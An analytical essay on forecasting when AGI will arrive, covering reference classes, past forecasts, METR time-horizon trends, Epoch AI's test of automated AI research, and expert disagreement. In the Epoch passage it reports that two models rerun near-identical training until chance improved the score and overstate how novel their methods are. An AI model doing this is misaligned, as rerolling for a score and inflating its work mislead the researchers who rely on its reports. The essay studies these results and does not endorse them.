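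After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The second wave of excitement, in the early 1980s, was mostly about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow tasks. Muehlhauser therefore found only one period of excessive optimism about AGI. The optimists knew one another and shared ideas about how the mind worked, so their failed forecasts are closer to one observation than to dozens.

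Their mistake can also easily seem more obvious than it was. *AI prediction case study 1*, which examines the plan for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, warns that hindsight makes people think everyone should have seen a failure coming. Muehlhauser guesses that he would have found the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's criticisms persuasive at the time, but he isn't confident.

If nobody has built AGI yet, every forecast whose date has passed was too early. That would be true whether AGI arrives in 2030 or in 2130, so these failed forecasts favour neither date. They only show that AGI hasn't arrived, which Davidson's model already takes into account. A forecaster who lowers her estimate for the seventy years of failure to build AGI and then lowers it again for the failed predictions is counting the same evidence twice. She can fairly conclude that experts' dates are poor evidence, which is a reason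 to stay near her prior, whatever it is.

For the same reason, no forecast of AGI can yet have proved too late, unless AGI is already here, as the *Nature* Comment holds, in which case many have. Anyone looking for forecasts that were too late has to look at lesser achievements.

### Recent forecasts that were too slow

In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares their short-term predictions with what happened. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across this and three tests of language models, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of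 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

Todd's scoring covers the 18 months up to October 2026 and includes his own predictions for a forecasting panel. In the next table, FrontierMath is a test of very hard mathematics and LiveCodeBench Pro is a test of competitive programming. The time horizon is the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

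| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Solving an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | Apparently September 2026 |
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
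| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd was more optimistic about AI than most of the panel, so the typical errors on the two tests were larger than his. The researchers were furthest off. They expected to wait about 30 years for something that seems to have taken less than two. Todd had given it only a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

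Some forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI automating its own development and reaching superintelligence within about three years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that AI had progressed at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later revised to about 75%. They were grading their own work, but Todd's range of 70% to 90% is close to their estimates. The scenario did underestimate how much AI companies would earn, projecting $38 billion a year for the largest one in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

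The verdict depends a good deal on whose forecasts one collects. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the "loudest" public predictions. Of the five it has settled, it counts one as a success (the Olympiad gold medal) and four as failures, including Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. A list of the loudest predictions is likely to contain many extreme ones. Loud sceptics can do badly too. Luu's *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* recalls that Zitron, a prominent critic of the AI industry, described Meta as "kind of a dying company" in November 2024. Meta's revenue grew by 22% the next year.

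A group that followed AI closely did much better than Todd's panel. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast of 421 people for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were slightly too optimistic about a software engineering test (88% forecast, 80.9% actual) and too pessimistic about a cybersecurity one (62% forecast, 82% actual). They also underestimated the annualised revenue of three AI companies, predicting $16 billion when it was $30.4 billion. Half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. So the claim that almost everyone underestimated AI is true of superforecasters, the public and most researchers, but less so of the enthusiasts whom sceptics usually have in mind.

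Timing also biases Todd's results slightly towards finding predictions too slow. By October 2026, progress could already have passed the level predicted for the end of the year, but few year-end predictions could yet have proved too fast. His median prediction of $225 billion in revenue across the leading companies by the end of the year may still prove too optimistic.

Forecasters do not underestimate every technology. In the 2022 tournament, they were far too optimistic about climate technology. Experts expected machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The reference class of predictions about new technology therefore includes errors in both directions. Only the narrower class of recent predictions about AI shows a consistent bias, and it covers just a few years.

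### From test scores to the date of AGI

People who have underestimated AI's progress on tests are not necessarily putting AGI too late as well. They would be if they had based their AGI dates on expected test scores, because scores that rise faster than expected should then bring those dates forward. But people can expect rapid progress on tests and still expect AGI late.

Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, who argues that AGI is several decades away. He and forecasters such as Eli Lifland disagree less about how fast scores will rise than about how much the scores mean. In the survey as a whole, people who expected human-level machines after 2030 predicted the 2025 results about as well as people who expected such machines sooner. They did slightly better, but the difference could be chance. The results therefore gave little reason to favor either group's view over the other's (a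 Bayes factor near 1).

The 2022 tournament offers a similar test. The experts gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, so someone who had trusted the two groups equally should now give the experts about 79% of the weight. The three other AI results also favoured the experts, by factors of 2.2 to 3.5, but all four results have much the same cause, so she shouldn't simply multiply the factors together. Even trusting the experts completely wouldn't give her an early forecast, because they gave only a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, though that is much higher than the superforecasters' 1%. And across all the questions with known answers, the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between people's short-term accuracy and their views about long-term risks.

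The early history of AI shows the risk of reading too much into a milestone. Some of the first researchers believed that a program able to play great chess would have captured the core of human thought. In 1957 Simon predicted a computer chess champion within ten years. It took forty, and the computer that finally beat the world champion could do almost nothing else.

The recent results in mathematics are harder to dismiss, because the problems had no known answers and many people thought solving them would require the originality that AI lacked. Todd says he had expected a larger gap between solving difficult set problems and having new insights. Anyone who relied on that gap to forecast late AGI has lost some of her evidence. She can still point out that a proof is unusually easy to check, unlike success at running a company or learning a job. She can also note that most forecasters correctly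 expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now.

Correcting for the bias gives very different dates depending on which past case is used. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's more recent survey had a median of 2050 for AGI, 24 years from now. In August 2025, Todd expected AI to need more than four years to reach roughly the FrontierMath score it reached in one. If AGI likewise takes a quarter of the time the experts expect, their median becomes 2032. But Good expected his artificial brain in about 20 years, and 67 years have passed. If AGI takes three times as long as today's experts expect, their median becomes 2098.

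| Correction to the experts' median | Median | Chance of AGI within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Divide the wait by four, as with FrontierMath | 2032 | 69% |
| None | 2050 | 25% |
| Multiply the wait by three, as with Good's forecast | 2098 | 9% |

(The last column assumes that AGI has the same chance of arriving each year if it hasn't arrived already.) Kokotajlo criticises such corrections because people choose their size by intuition and rarely look for biases in the opposite direction. The early forecasts have the advantage that they were about human-level AI, while the recent ones are about the systems that exist today. Nobody can measure the right correction for AGI because, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes, the field lacks resolved forecasts for calibration.

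Two other pieces of evidence that people cite are weaker than they look. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* points out that between 2021 and 2023 the forecasting site Metaculus moved its date for general AI from 2049 to 2037 and then to 2033, and treats this as a sign that fast progress surprised forecasters. It probably did, but the change doesn't show that the earlier forecast was wrong, and 2049 may still prove more accurate. The same page notes that in 1903, about two months before the Wright brothers flew, the *New York Times* thought a working flying machine might take one to ten million years. Someone chose that example because it was so badly wrong, and a sceptic can answer with Good's predicted date of 1978, which was too early.

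### Choosing and mixing classes

No single class fits AGI well, so a forecaster might average several. If she treats Davidson's upper limits as estimates and weights his four classes equally, using the conservative figure for ambitious technologies, the chance of AGI within ten years is 4.3%. Adding the ancient ambitions at nearly zero lowers it to 3.4%, while adding the 25% implied by the experts' median instead raises it to 8.4%. This is partition dependence again, with classes in place of years, because the average depends largely on which classes she lists.

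Davidson tries to avoid this by drawing a first-trial probability from each class and weighting it by the class's relevance to AGI. He hopes that several weak comparisons can together narrow the range more than any one of them could, which they can if their weaknesses differ. But the weights come from his views about whether building AGI is more like developing a technology or proving a theorem, rather than from facts about the past.

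Statistics can help when there are many predictions to make. An insurer with a million customers can try out different ways of grouping them and keep the one that best predicts who dies. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that making many predictions at once eases the problem, but that purely statistical tools can't solve it for an individual case. AGI is an individual case, but a forecaster could still apply a method to hundreds of past technologies and see whether its predictions came true on average, as a larger version of Davidson's check on the ten technologies of 2020. This would catch a method that was absurdly optimistic or pessimistic about technology in general, though AGI might still be an exception.

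None of these methods is neutral, but a forecaster's choice of class is easier to defend if she names it before working out the number it gives, and accepts what the same class would imply about fusion power or a cure for ageing. If she then says 4%, several ordinary comparisons support her. If she says 1%, she has to explain why AGI is more like teleportation than like the technologies on Davidson's list. If she says 50%, she needs evidence about AI itself with a factor of at least 12, because none of Davidson's classes gives a number that high.

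## Continuing trends against missing ideas

None of Davidson's reference classes takes account of what AI systems can do today, which is where people who expect AGI soon usually start. Their argument requires that AI's measured abilities keep growing quickly and that, once those abilities have grown far enough, they amount to AGI. Someone who expects AGI late needs only one of these claims to be false.

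A forecaster who can't decide about either condition might give each a 50% chance. If the two are independent, the chance that both hold is 25%. The next table shows what probability she would have to give each condition to reach other forecasts, and how strong the evidence for or against each condition would have to be to move her there from 50%.

| Chance of AGI within ten years by this route | Chance of each condition | Bayes factor for each condition |
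|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 9 against |
| 5% | 22% | 3.5 against |
| 25% | 50% | none |
| 50% | 71% | 2.4 for |
| 95% | 97.5% | 38 for |

This arithmetic considerably favours the late side. Someone with no opinion on either condition, who gives each even odds, ends up with a 25% chance of AGI within ten years. A sceptic can also reach 5% by doubting mainly one condition, giving the trend even odds and the skills 10%. An enthusiast can't become as confident through one condition alone, because even certainty about it gives only 50% if the other stays at even odds.

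But 25% is far from a confident late forecast. To get down to 5%, a sceptic would have to give the two conditions probabilities such as 20% and 25%. The possibility that the trend might break, or that something might be missing, justifies going no lower than even odds on each condition. To go lower, the sceptic needs reasons to think that the trend probably will break or that something probably is missing.

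Giving each condition even odds is also a choice. If the forecaster split the second condition into three (that AI will learn on the job, show good judgement and have original ideas), even odds on all four conditions would give 6%, even though she had learned nothing new about AI. The original two conditions may not be independent either. If both depend on whether present training methods work outside mathematics and coding, the chance that both hold could be as high as 50%.

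### What METR measures

The best-known evidence for the first condition comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes *AI 2027*, which called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR first finds out how long a human expert takes to complete each task, most of which involve software. It then has an AI system attempt the tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures. If $p$ is the chance that the system completes a task that takes a person time $t$, the curve is

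$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

Here $\alpha$ reflects how capable the system is, and $\beta$ reflects how much its odds of success fall each time the task doubles in length. The system's time horizon is the value of $t$ at which $p$ is one half. GPT-4's was about 4 minutes. The horizon measures task length by how long a person takes, and the AI may finish much sooner.

In January, METR (2026) estimated that the longest horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth per year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

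The faster growth may not last. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, noted the tenfold yearly growth and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Companies had been moving computing power into reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful attempts. Once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of the total, companies can't keep increasing it so quickly. By November 2026 the slowdown hadn't shown up in METR's figures.

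Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's earlier set of 228 tasks. They found that tasks taking a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes, while outside that range difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, and some of the early growth in time horizons reflected less progress than it seemed to. But the best systems' time horizons had passed 30 minutes by March 2025, so this can't explain the growth since then, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that growth has been exponential.

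METR had no valid human timings for 29% of those tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way, but that is only about four months of progress at the present rate. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could change the doubling time.

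Long tasks are also scarce, so estimates for the best systems are very noisy. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) cites an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The speed of the trend is better established than any one system's position on it.

### How long the trend has to last

A year of full-time work is about 2,000 hours, and a forty-year career is about 80,000. The next table shows how long growth from 27 hours would have to continue to reach each.

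| Time horizon | Doublings needed | If doubling takes 3.6 months | If doubling takes 7 months | Slowest doubling that gets there in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A month of work | 2.6 | 9 months | 1.5 years | 46 months |
| A year of work | 6.2 | 1.9 years | 3.6 years | 19 months |
| A career | 11.5 | 3.5 years | 6.7 years | 10 months |

Growth could slow to a third of its present speed and still reach a forty-year task by 2036, so a forecast of early AGI doesn't depend on the present speed lasting ten years.

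Schubert puts the burden of proof on people who predict that a trend will break, while Tsvi puts it on those who extrapolate the trend. In his July 2025 dialogue with Demski, Tsvi demanded to know what justified the induction.

The history of Moore's law supports each of them on a different point. Nguyen and Fithian mention that the *New York Times* has compared METR's chart to it. In 1965 Gordon Moore expected the number of components on a chip to keep doubling every year for at least a decade. In 1975 he lengthened the doubling time to two years, and growth continued for decades more while people kept predicting its end. Someone who predicted each year that the trend would break would have been wrong nearly every time. But clock speeds, which had risen along with the number of components, levelled off in the mid-2000s while the number kept growing. Someone who in 2000 correctly extrapolated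 the component count would have been wrong to infer that clock speeds would keep rising too.

The burden of proof also depends on how far ahead the forecast extends. METR's trend goes back to GPT-2 in February 2019, nearly eight years ago. For someone with no reason to expect it to end at any particular time, Gott's formula gives it about an 89% chance of lasting another year, 81% of lasting the 1.9 years in the table, 54% of lasting the 6.7 years, and 44% of lasting ten. Schubert is therefore right about the next year or two, but a prediction of ten more years of growth needs an argument.

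The trend might end, though. Demski points out that AI progress has relied on exponentially growing investment in computing, and that this growth can't continue past 2030 unless something extreme happens. He thinks the yearly chance of superintelligence will drop sharply after that if nobody has built it. If the horizon stops growing at the end of 2029, it would reach about 17 years of work with a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about six months of work with a doubling time of seven months. A sceptic who expects both the slower rate and an end in 2029 has a fairly good argument against the first condition.

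### Whether the measured skills are enough

If the trend has a 70% chance of lasting long enough, a sceptic who wants to reach 5% overall can give the second condition only about a 7% chance. She would have to be 93% sure that AI able to complete years of measured work would still fall short of AGI.

A computer program can check the answers to most of METR's tasks. Reinforcement learning works well on such tasks, but it is harder to use where success is vague or slow to show, as in choosing a research direction. Kinniment and colleagues therefore also tried tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one of them, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On coding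 and optimisation tasks, however, Kinniment and colleagues found that the models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried the same tasks, and the models were improving on the hard-to-score tasks too.

The coding results raise a problem for some early forecasts. Because people also fail at long tasks, the forum post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* estimated the length of the longest tasks on which AI was at least as reliable as METR's human participants. That length was doubling every 1.9 months, which suggested that AI would reach human-level horizons in about 2026 or 2027. On coding tasks, this seems to have happened roughly on schedule. Yet the same models can't design a useful test, so matching people on the measured tasks has not been enough for AGI, though the remaining gap could still close quickly.

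Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's trend with OpenAI's and Google's figures for AI performance in their own daily work. He used the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. For the same models, the trend-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models in September, he put the trend-based figure at 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies that OpenAI's was about 12 minutes.

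The factor of 133 is probably too large. Naam converted a different index of AI ability into time horizons. METR's own figure of 27 hours in November was for a 50% success rate, so the horizon at 80% must be shorter. He also considers the objections that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible and that Anthropic may be well ahead of its rivals. But even a horizon of several hours on METR's tasks would be far longer than 12 minutes.

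A gap of constant size would matter little over ten years, because a factor of 33 is about five doublings, which take 18 months at the present rate and three years at the old one. Naam's more serious finding is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than METR's trend between June and October. Four months is a short period, but several years of the same pattern would be strong evidence that the measured skills don't carry over to ordinary work.

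### AI that does AI research

Some forecasters who expect AGI soon think AI doesn't have to be good at everything if it can do AI research and find whatever is still missing. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe how the research group Epoch AI tested this with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Epoch AI chose a recent training method that the models couldn't have read about, in which an AI system learns from its own earlier mistakes. It then gave each model 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and asked it to invent a method that would beat a strong existing one.

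Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but its method slowed training down. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after adjusting for this, and even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved 2%, according to Owen's full report, too little to count as an improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and both presented their methods as more novel than they were. Two newer models, whose training data probably described the human method, did better but still didn't match it, so the models had trouble carrying out a known idea as well as coming up with a new one.

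This is good evidence that AI could not replace AI researchers in the autumn of 2026, but weaker evidence about 2036. If AGI were six years away, today's models would probably still fail such a test. If a forecaster thinks failure was 85% likely given AGI within ten years and 97% likely otherwise, the Bayes factor against AGI within ten years is only 1.1. The test also covered just one method, which Epoch AI chose because it had worked. Many human researchers with the same budget might have failed to invent anything as good.

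AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reached a similar conclusion from two case studies. Agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected both results.

AI can speed up research without being able to do it alone. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the size of this effect at one company. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase, and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop that contribution from growing. However, researchers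 at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret the evidence, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of the conclusion on trust.

### Tsvi and Demski on missing ideas

In their dialogue *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi and Demski argued about whether progress in language models leads to AGI. Demski began by comparing the models to students at different stages of school. By his comparison, GPT-1 wrote roughly like a primary-school pupil in 2018, and by 2024 Claude 3 Opus was at about the level of a graduate student in every subject. He thought it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped right around human level.

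Tsvi answered that there would be no coincidence, because these systems learn mostly from what people have written. Demski accepted that this defeated his argument and offered a better one. A system that only imitates text can't do much better than the people who wrote it. If people rate its answers, the limit rises to what they can recognise as good. If it trains on problems with checkable answers, it can find solutions that nobody has written down. AI companies had introduced both changes within the previous four years, and Demski saw no reason why they should be the last.

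Tsvi thinks AI is instead missing a number of algorithmic ideas that a strong mind needs, which evolution found through a very long search and people mostly haven't found yet. A child works out for herself what a chair is and later learns the word for it, while a language model gets the concept from human text. Tsvi thinks AGI needs the child's ability. He also thinks most researchers never have a deep enough idea and a few have one in a lifetime, so giving them ten times as much free time wouldn't produce such ideas ten times as fast. He accepted that AI could speed up the research that leads to AGI, but probably not by much more than a factor of two. The speed-up at Anthropic is about that large, but he wouldn't count most of the company's work as research that leads to AGI. He gave what the AI companies were doing less than a 4% chance of producing AGI by 2030.

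Demski asked why AGI should depend on such rare insights. A programmer can often make an algorithm ten times faster by finding several small improvements, and AI had mostly advanced that way. Historically, progress has come from both small improvements and rare insights, so the comparison settles little. To support a confident late forecast, Tsvi would need to show that several deep ideas are missing and that researchers have to find them in sequence. If each idea took about four years, six missing ideas would be enough to support that forecast, but four would not.

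Tsvi argued that general intelligence probably requires several algorithmic ideas, which computer hardware doesn't contain by default, just as a pile of steel isn't a bridge. He saw no strong evidence that people already have most of these ideas, so he concluded that forecasts should stay fairly uninformed, and that an uninformed forecast is "smeared out, aka 'long'". Demski replied that the same reasoning would put bridges far in the future, although the chance of a bridge rises a lot when people are trying to build one. The step from "smeared out" to "long" is also doubtful, because Anna's forecast was smeared over 90 years and still gave AGI a 33% chance within ten. The argument does count against Demski's 50% chance of AGI by 2029, and Tsvi said he would have found 15% much less strange.

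They also disagreed about data. Language models learn from far more text than a person ever encounters. In the BabyLM Challenge, researchers train them on about as much language as a person learns from, and some of these models reached the level of GPT-2. Demski concluded that language models don't fundamentally need huge amounts of data, and that with more money the same method might produce much better models. Tsvi replied that the models did much worse. Both readings are fair, since nobody had shown that a system as good as the best current ones could learn from so little.

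Some of the dialogue's examples are now out of date. Demski agreed that models were bad at new problems. When he asked one to prove a new theorem, the proof usually assumed what it was supposed to prove, and the mistake was just harder to spot in newer versions. By October 2026, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics, and it couldn't have memorised those proofs because nobody had found them yet. Demski had also complained that a model could explain category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, but made basic mistakes when applying it in a slightly unfamiliar way. That weakness can hardly be general any more. The difference in how much data people and models need is a better example for Tsvi today.

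Tsvi could say that proving theorems turned out to need less intelligence than people thought, as he says of other work that AI has taken over. He calls this the "missing update", and chess was a clear case. But if a sceptic explains every surprise this way, no success can change her forecast. Demski compared this to finding God in whatever science hasn't explained yet, and asked for a concrete prediction, such as a test of analogies that language models would keep failing. Suppose that in 2025 a sceptic gave AI a 50% chance of proving important new theorems by now if AGI was within ten years, and a 20% chance if it wasn't. AI's success is then evidence for AGI within ten years by a factor of 2.5, and she can't fairly decide afterwards that theorems were never a test.

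The whack-a-mole comparison came from AI safety, where a single missed problem in a superintelligent system could be fatal. Demski replies that capabilities researchers can keep trying. That makes eventual success likely, but it doesn't show when success would come. If fixing each shortcoming revealed the next, and each took a year, ten of them would take the whole decade. Demski also replies that AI could take over the work, but that depends on AI being able to do research, and the results of Epoch AI's test are evidence against that for now.

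### If present methods stall

Even if present methods don't lead to AGI, another method might. Let $q$ be the chance that both conditions hold, and $r$ the chance that researchers reach AGI within ten years in some other way if they don't. Then

$$P(\text{AGI within ten years}) = q + (1-q)\,r$$

With $q$ at 25% and $r$ at 10%, the forecast is 32.5%. To get it down to 5%, a sceptic has to keep both numbers low. Davidson's model with a first-trial probability of 1/300 gives an $r$ of 2.6%, which limits $q$ to about 2.5%. If $r$ is above 5%, no argument against present methods can justify a confident late forecast.

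A new approach can spread fast once somebody finds it. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and ChatGPT came out five years later. There are now many more researchers and much more computing power to test a new design. But if present methods stalled, investors might leave the field, and the stall would suggest that AGI is harder than people had hoped. Both are reasons for a low $r$, though they don't show that it is below 5%.

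The essay's estimate of less than a 0.1% chance of AGI by 2032 requires both $q$ and $r$ to be below one in a thousand over that period. If changes like the two that Demski described keep arriving about every two years, there will be two or three more by 2032, and each must have less than about a one in 2,500 chance of leading to AGI. A defender of the essay could say that those were only changes in training and AGI needs something deeper. Deeper changes are rarer. If we count the breakthrough of deep neural networks in image recognition in 2012 and the transformer in 2017, there have been two in about fifteen years, which suggests slightly less than one more by 2032. Such a change would still need to have less than about a one in 800 chance of leading to AGI in time. The essay's requirement that AGI learn from as few examples as a person does makes such a low figure easier to defend, but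 it is hard to see how anyone could know this much about a discovery that nobody has made.

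## What disagreement among experts supports

A forecaster who can't settle these arguments herself might look at what well-informed people conclude from them, but their conclusions differ widely. In Forethought's essay, Ord argues that she should respond to this lasting disagreement with a forecast that covers a wide range of dates. He doesn't attribute the disagreement to stubbornness, because both camps have shortened their timelines as evidence came in.

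His first reason is that, to hold a narrow forecast, she would have to think that her epistemic peers, people as well placed to judge as she is, almost never see things more clearly than she does, when he says they do so half the time. Many of these peers also come from other fields, with evidence and rules of thumb that no single person can assess. His second reason is that many of the experts hold wide forecasts themselves.

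### The forecasts Ord cites

Ord quotes Kokotajlo's probability distribution for when AI will be at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely single year is 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by the end of that year. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord also divides the forecast by American presidential terms, with 28% in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. Kokotajlo therefore gave about a 76% chance of arrival by January 2037, so his forecast was early but well short of confident.

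As an example of a long timeline, Ord cites Erdil's median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Ord's own median is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. His threshold is AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. He gives this a 20% chance within five years, which together with his median implies a chance of roughly 45% within ten.

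Kokotajlo and Erdil have both since shortened their timelines. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for AI that could replace all of an AI company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported slightly shorter timelines again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. METR then found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. In November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected AI that could replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. They gave AI that could automate all white-collar work a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

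Kokotajlo said in late November, in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), that AI was more than 50% likely to be more competent than any human expert before 2029. Raising the probability for that date from 27% to 50% takes a Bayes factor of 2.7. Erdil gave a 10% to 20% chance of such an advance within three years, and his median for full automation is now 2040. If his probability rises steadily between those two points, it reaches 35% to 40% by the end of 2036. Ord chose Erdil to represent long timelines, but this estimate for the next ten years is several times the 5% that would make his forecast both confident and late.

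### Splitting the difference

Philosophers have argued for about twenty years over how much a person should revise a belief when a peer disagrees. David Christensen's example is a group of friends who divide a restaurant bill in their heads. One calculates that each share is $43, and another, who is just as good at arithmetic, gets $45. It would be odd for the first to argue that $43 is the right answer and so the second must have made a mistake. Before they compared results, she would have thought them both equally likely to make a mistake, and the disagreement alone doesn't change that.

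Adam Elga turned this into a general rule, the equal-weight view. Under this rule, when you and a peer disagree, you should consider yourself as likely to be the one who is right as you would have beforehand, setting aside your reasoning about the disputed question. For a true peer, that probability is one half.

Suppose Ben gives AGI a 4% chance within ten years and Kokotajlo gives it 76%. If Ben treats Kokotajlo as a peer and weights their forecasts equally, he moves to 40%. To stay at or below 5%, he can give Kokotajlo's forecast a weight of at most 1.4%. Likewise, an early forecaster at 96% who wants to stay above 95% can give Erdil's forecast, taken as 37%, a weight of at most 1.7%. On the equal-weight view, anyone with a confident forecast has to think the other side's forecast deserves almost no weight.

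Thomas Kelly objects to the equal-weight view because the original evidence still counts after two people compare conclusions. Suppose everything known about AI supports a 10% chance of AGI within ten years. One forecaster reads the evidence correctly and says 10%, and the other misreads it and says 50%. On that view, both should move to 30%. Kelly thinks the first forecaster has less reason to move, because the evidence still supports 10%, though she also has the other's opinion to consider. If both had misread the evidence and said 40% and 60%, meeting at 50% would not make either of them reasonable. Kelly accepts that opinions are evidence too, and that enough independent ones can outweigh a person's own reading.

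The usual answer to Kelly is that a forecaster who has read the evidence correctly can't tell that she has, because the forecaster who disagrees with her feels just as sure. That seems a good answer for someone who has spent a few weekends on the subject, but it is weaker for someone who can point to a particular mistake in the other forecaster's argument.

Elga's view also permits more disagreement than it first appears to. He discusses two people who disagree about abortion and find that they also disagree about many connected questions. Each then has grounds to think the other less reliable on the whole subject, so they aren't peers in his sense. Disagreements about AGI are often like this. Erdil says he and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether AI could keep improving itself very quickly with a fixed stock of computer chips. People who disagree about that also tend to disagree about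 what today's models show and how much test scores mean. Ben could therefore deny that Kokotajlo is his peer without breaking Elga's rule, but only by relying on his own contested views and being almost certain of them.

The disagreement also survives long discussion. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions, and that superforecasters and experts still disagreed about AI risk after months of structured debate. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two ideal reasoners with the same prior can't disagree if their current credences are common knowledge between them. So people who still disagree about AGI must have different priors, doubt each other's reasoning, or reason imperfectly. To the extent that the cause is different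 priors, averaging the experts' forecasts means averaging their priors, and that average needs as much justification as any single prior.

### From disagreement to width

Ord suggests that one "could do a lot worse" than a mixture of Kokotajlo's, Erdil's and the forecaster Ajeya Cotra's distributions. In a mixture, each year gets the average of the probabilities the experts gave it. The mixture's variance, a measure of spread, is the average variance of the experts' forecasts plus the variance of those forecasts' means. Disagreement therefore always widens a mixture, as Ord's argument requires.

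Other ways of combining forecasts don't have this effect. Suppose one expert's forecast is a bell curve centred on 2030 and another's is a bell curve centred on 2050, both with a standard deviation of five years. Each gives the decade from 2035 to 2045 about a 16% chance, and so does their mixture, which has two humps and a standard deviation of about 11 years. If we instead multiply the two curves together, take the square root and rescale, we get a single bell curve that is centred on 2040 and still has a standard deviation of five years. It gives a 68% chance to the same decade, which both experts thought unlikely.

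That result looks absurd for AGI, because 2040 is a poor guess if one expert is roughly right. Ord's reason for humility, that the other person may be the one who sees clearly, fits a mixture much better. But his conclusion needs this extra step, because disagreement among experts doesn't by itself imply that we should be uncertain.

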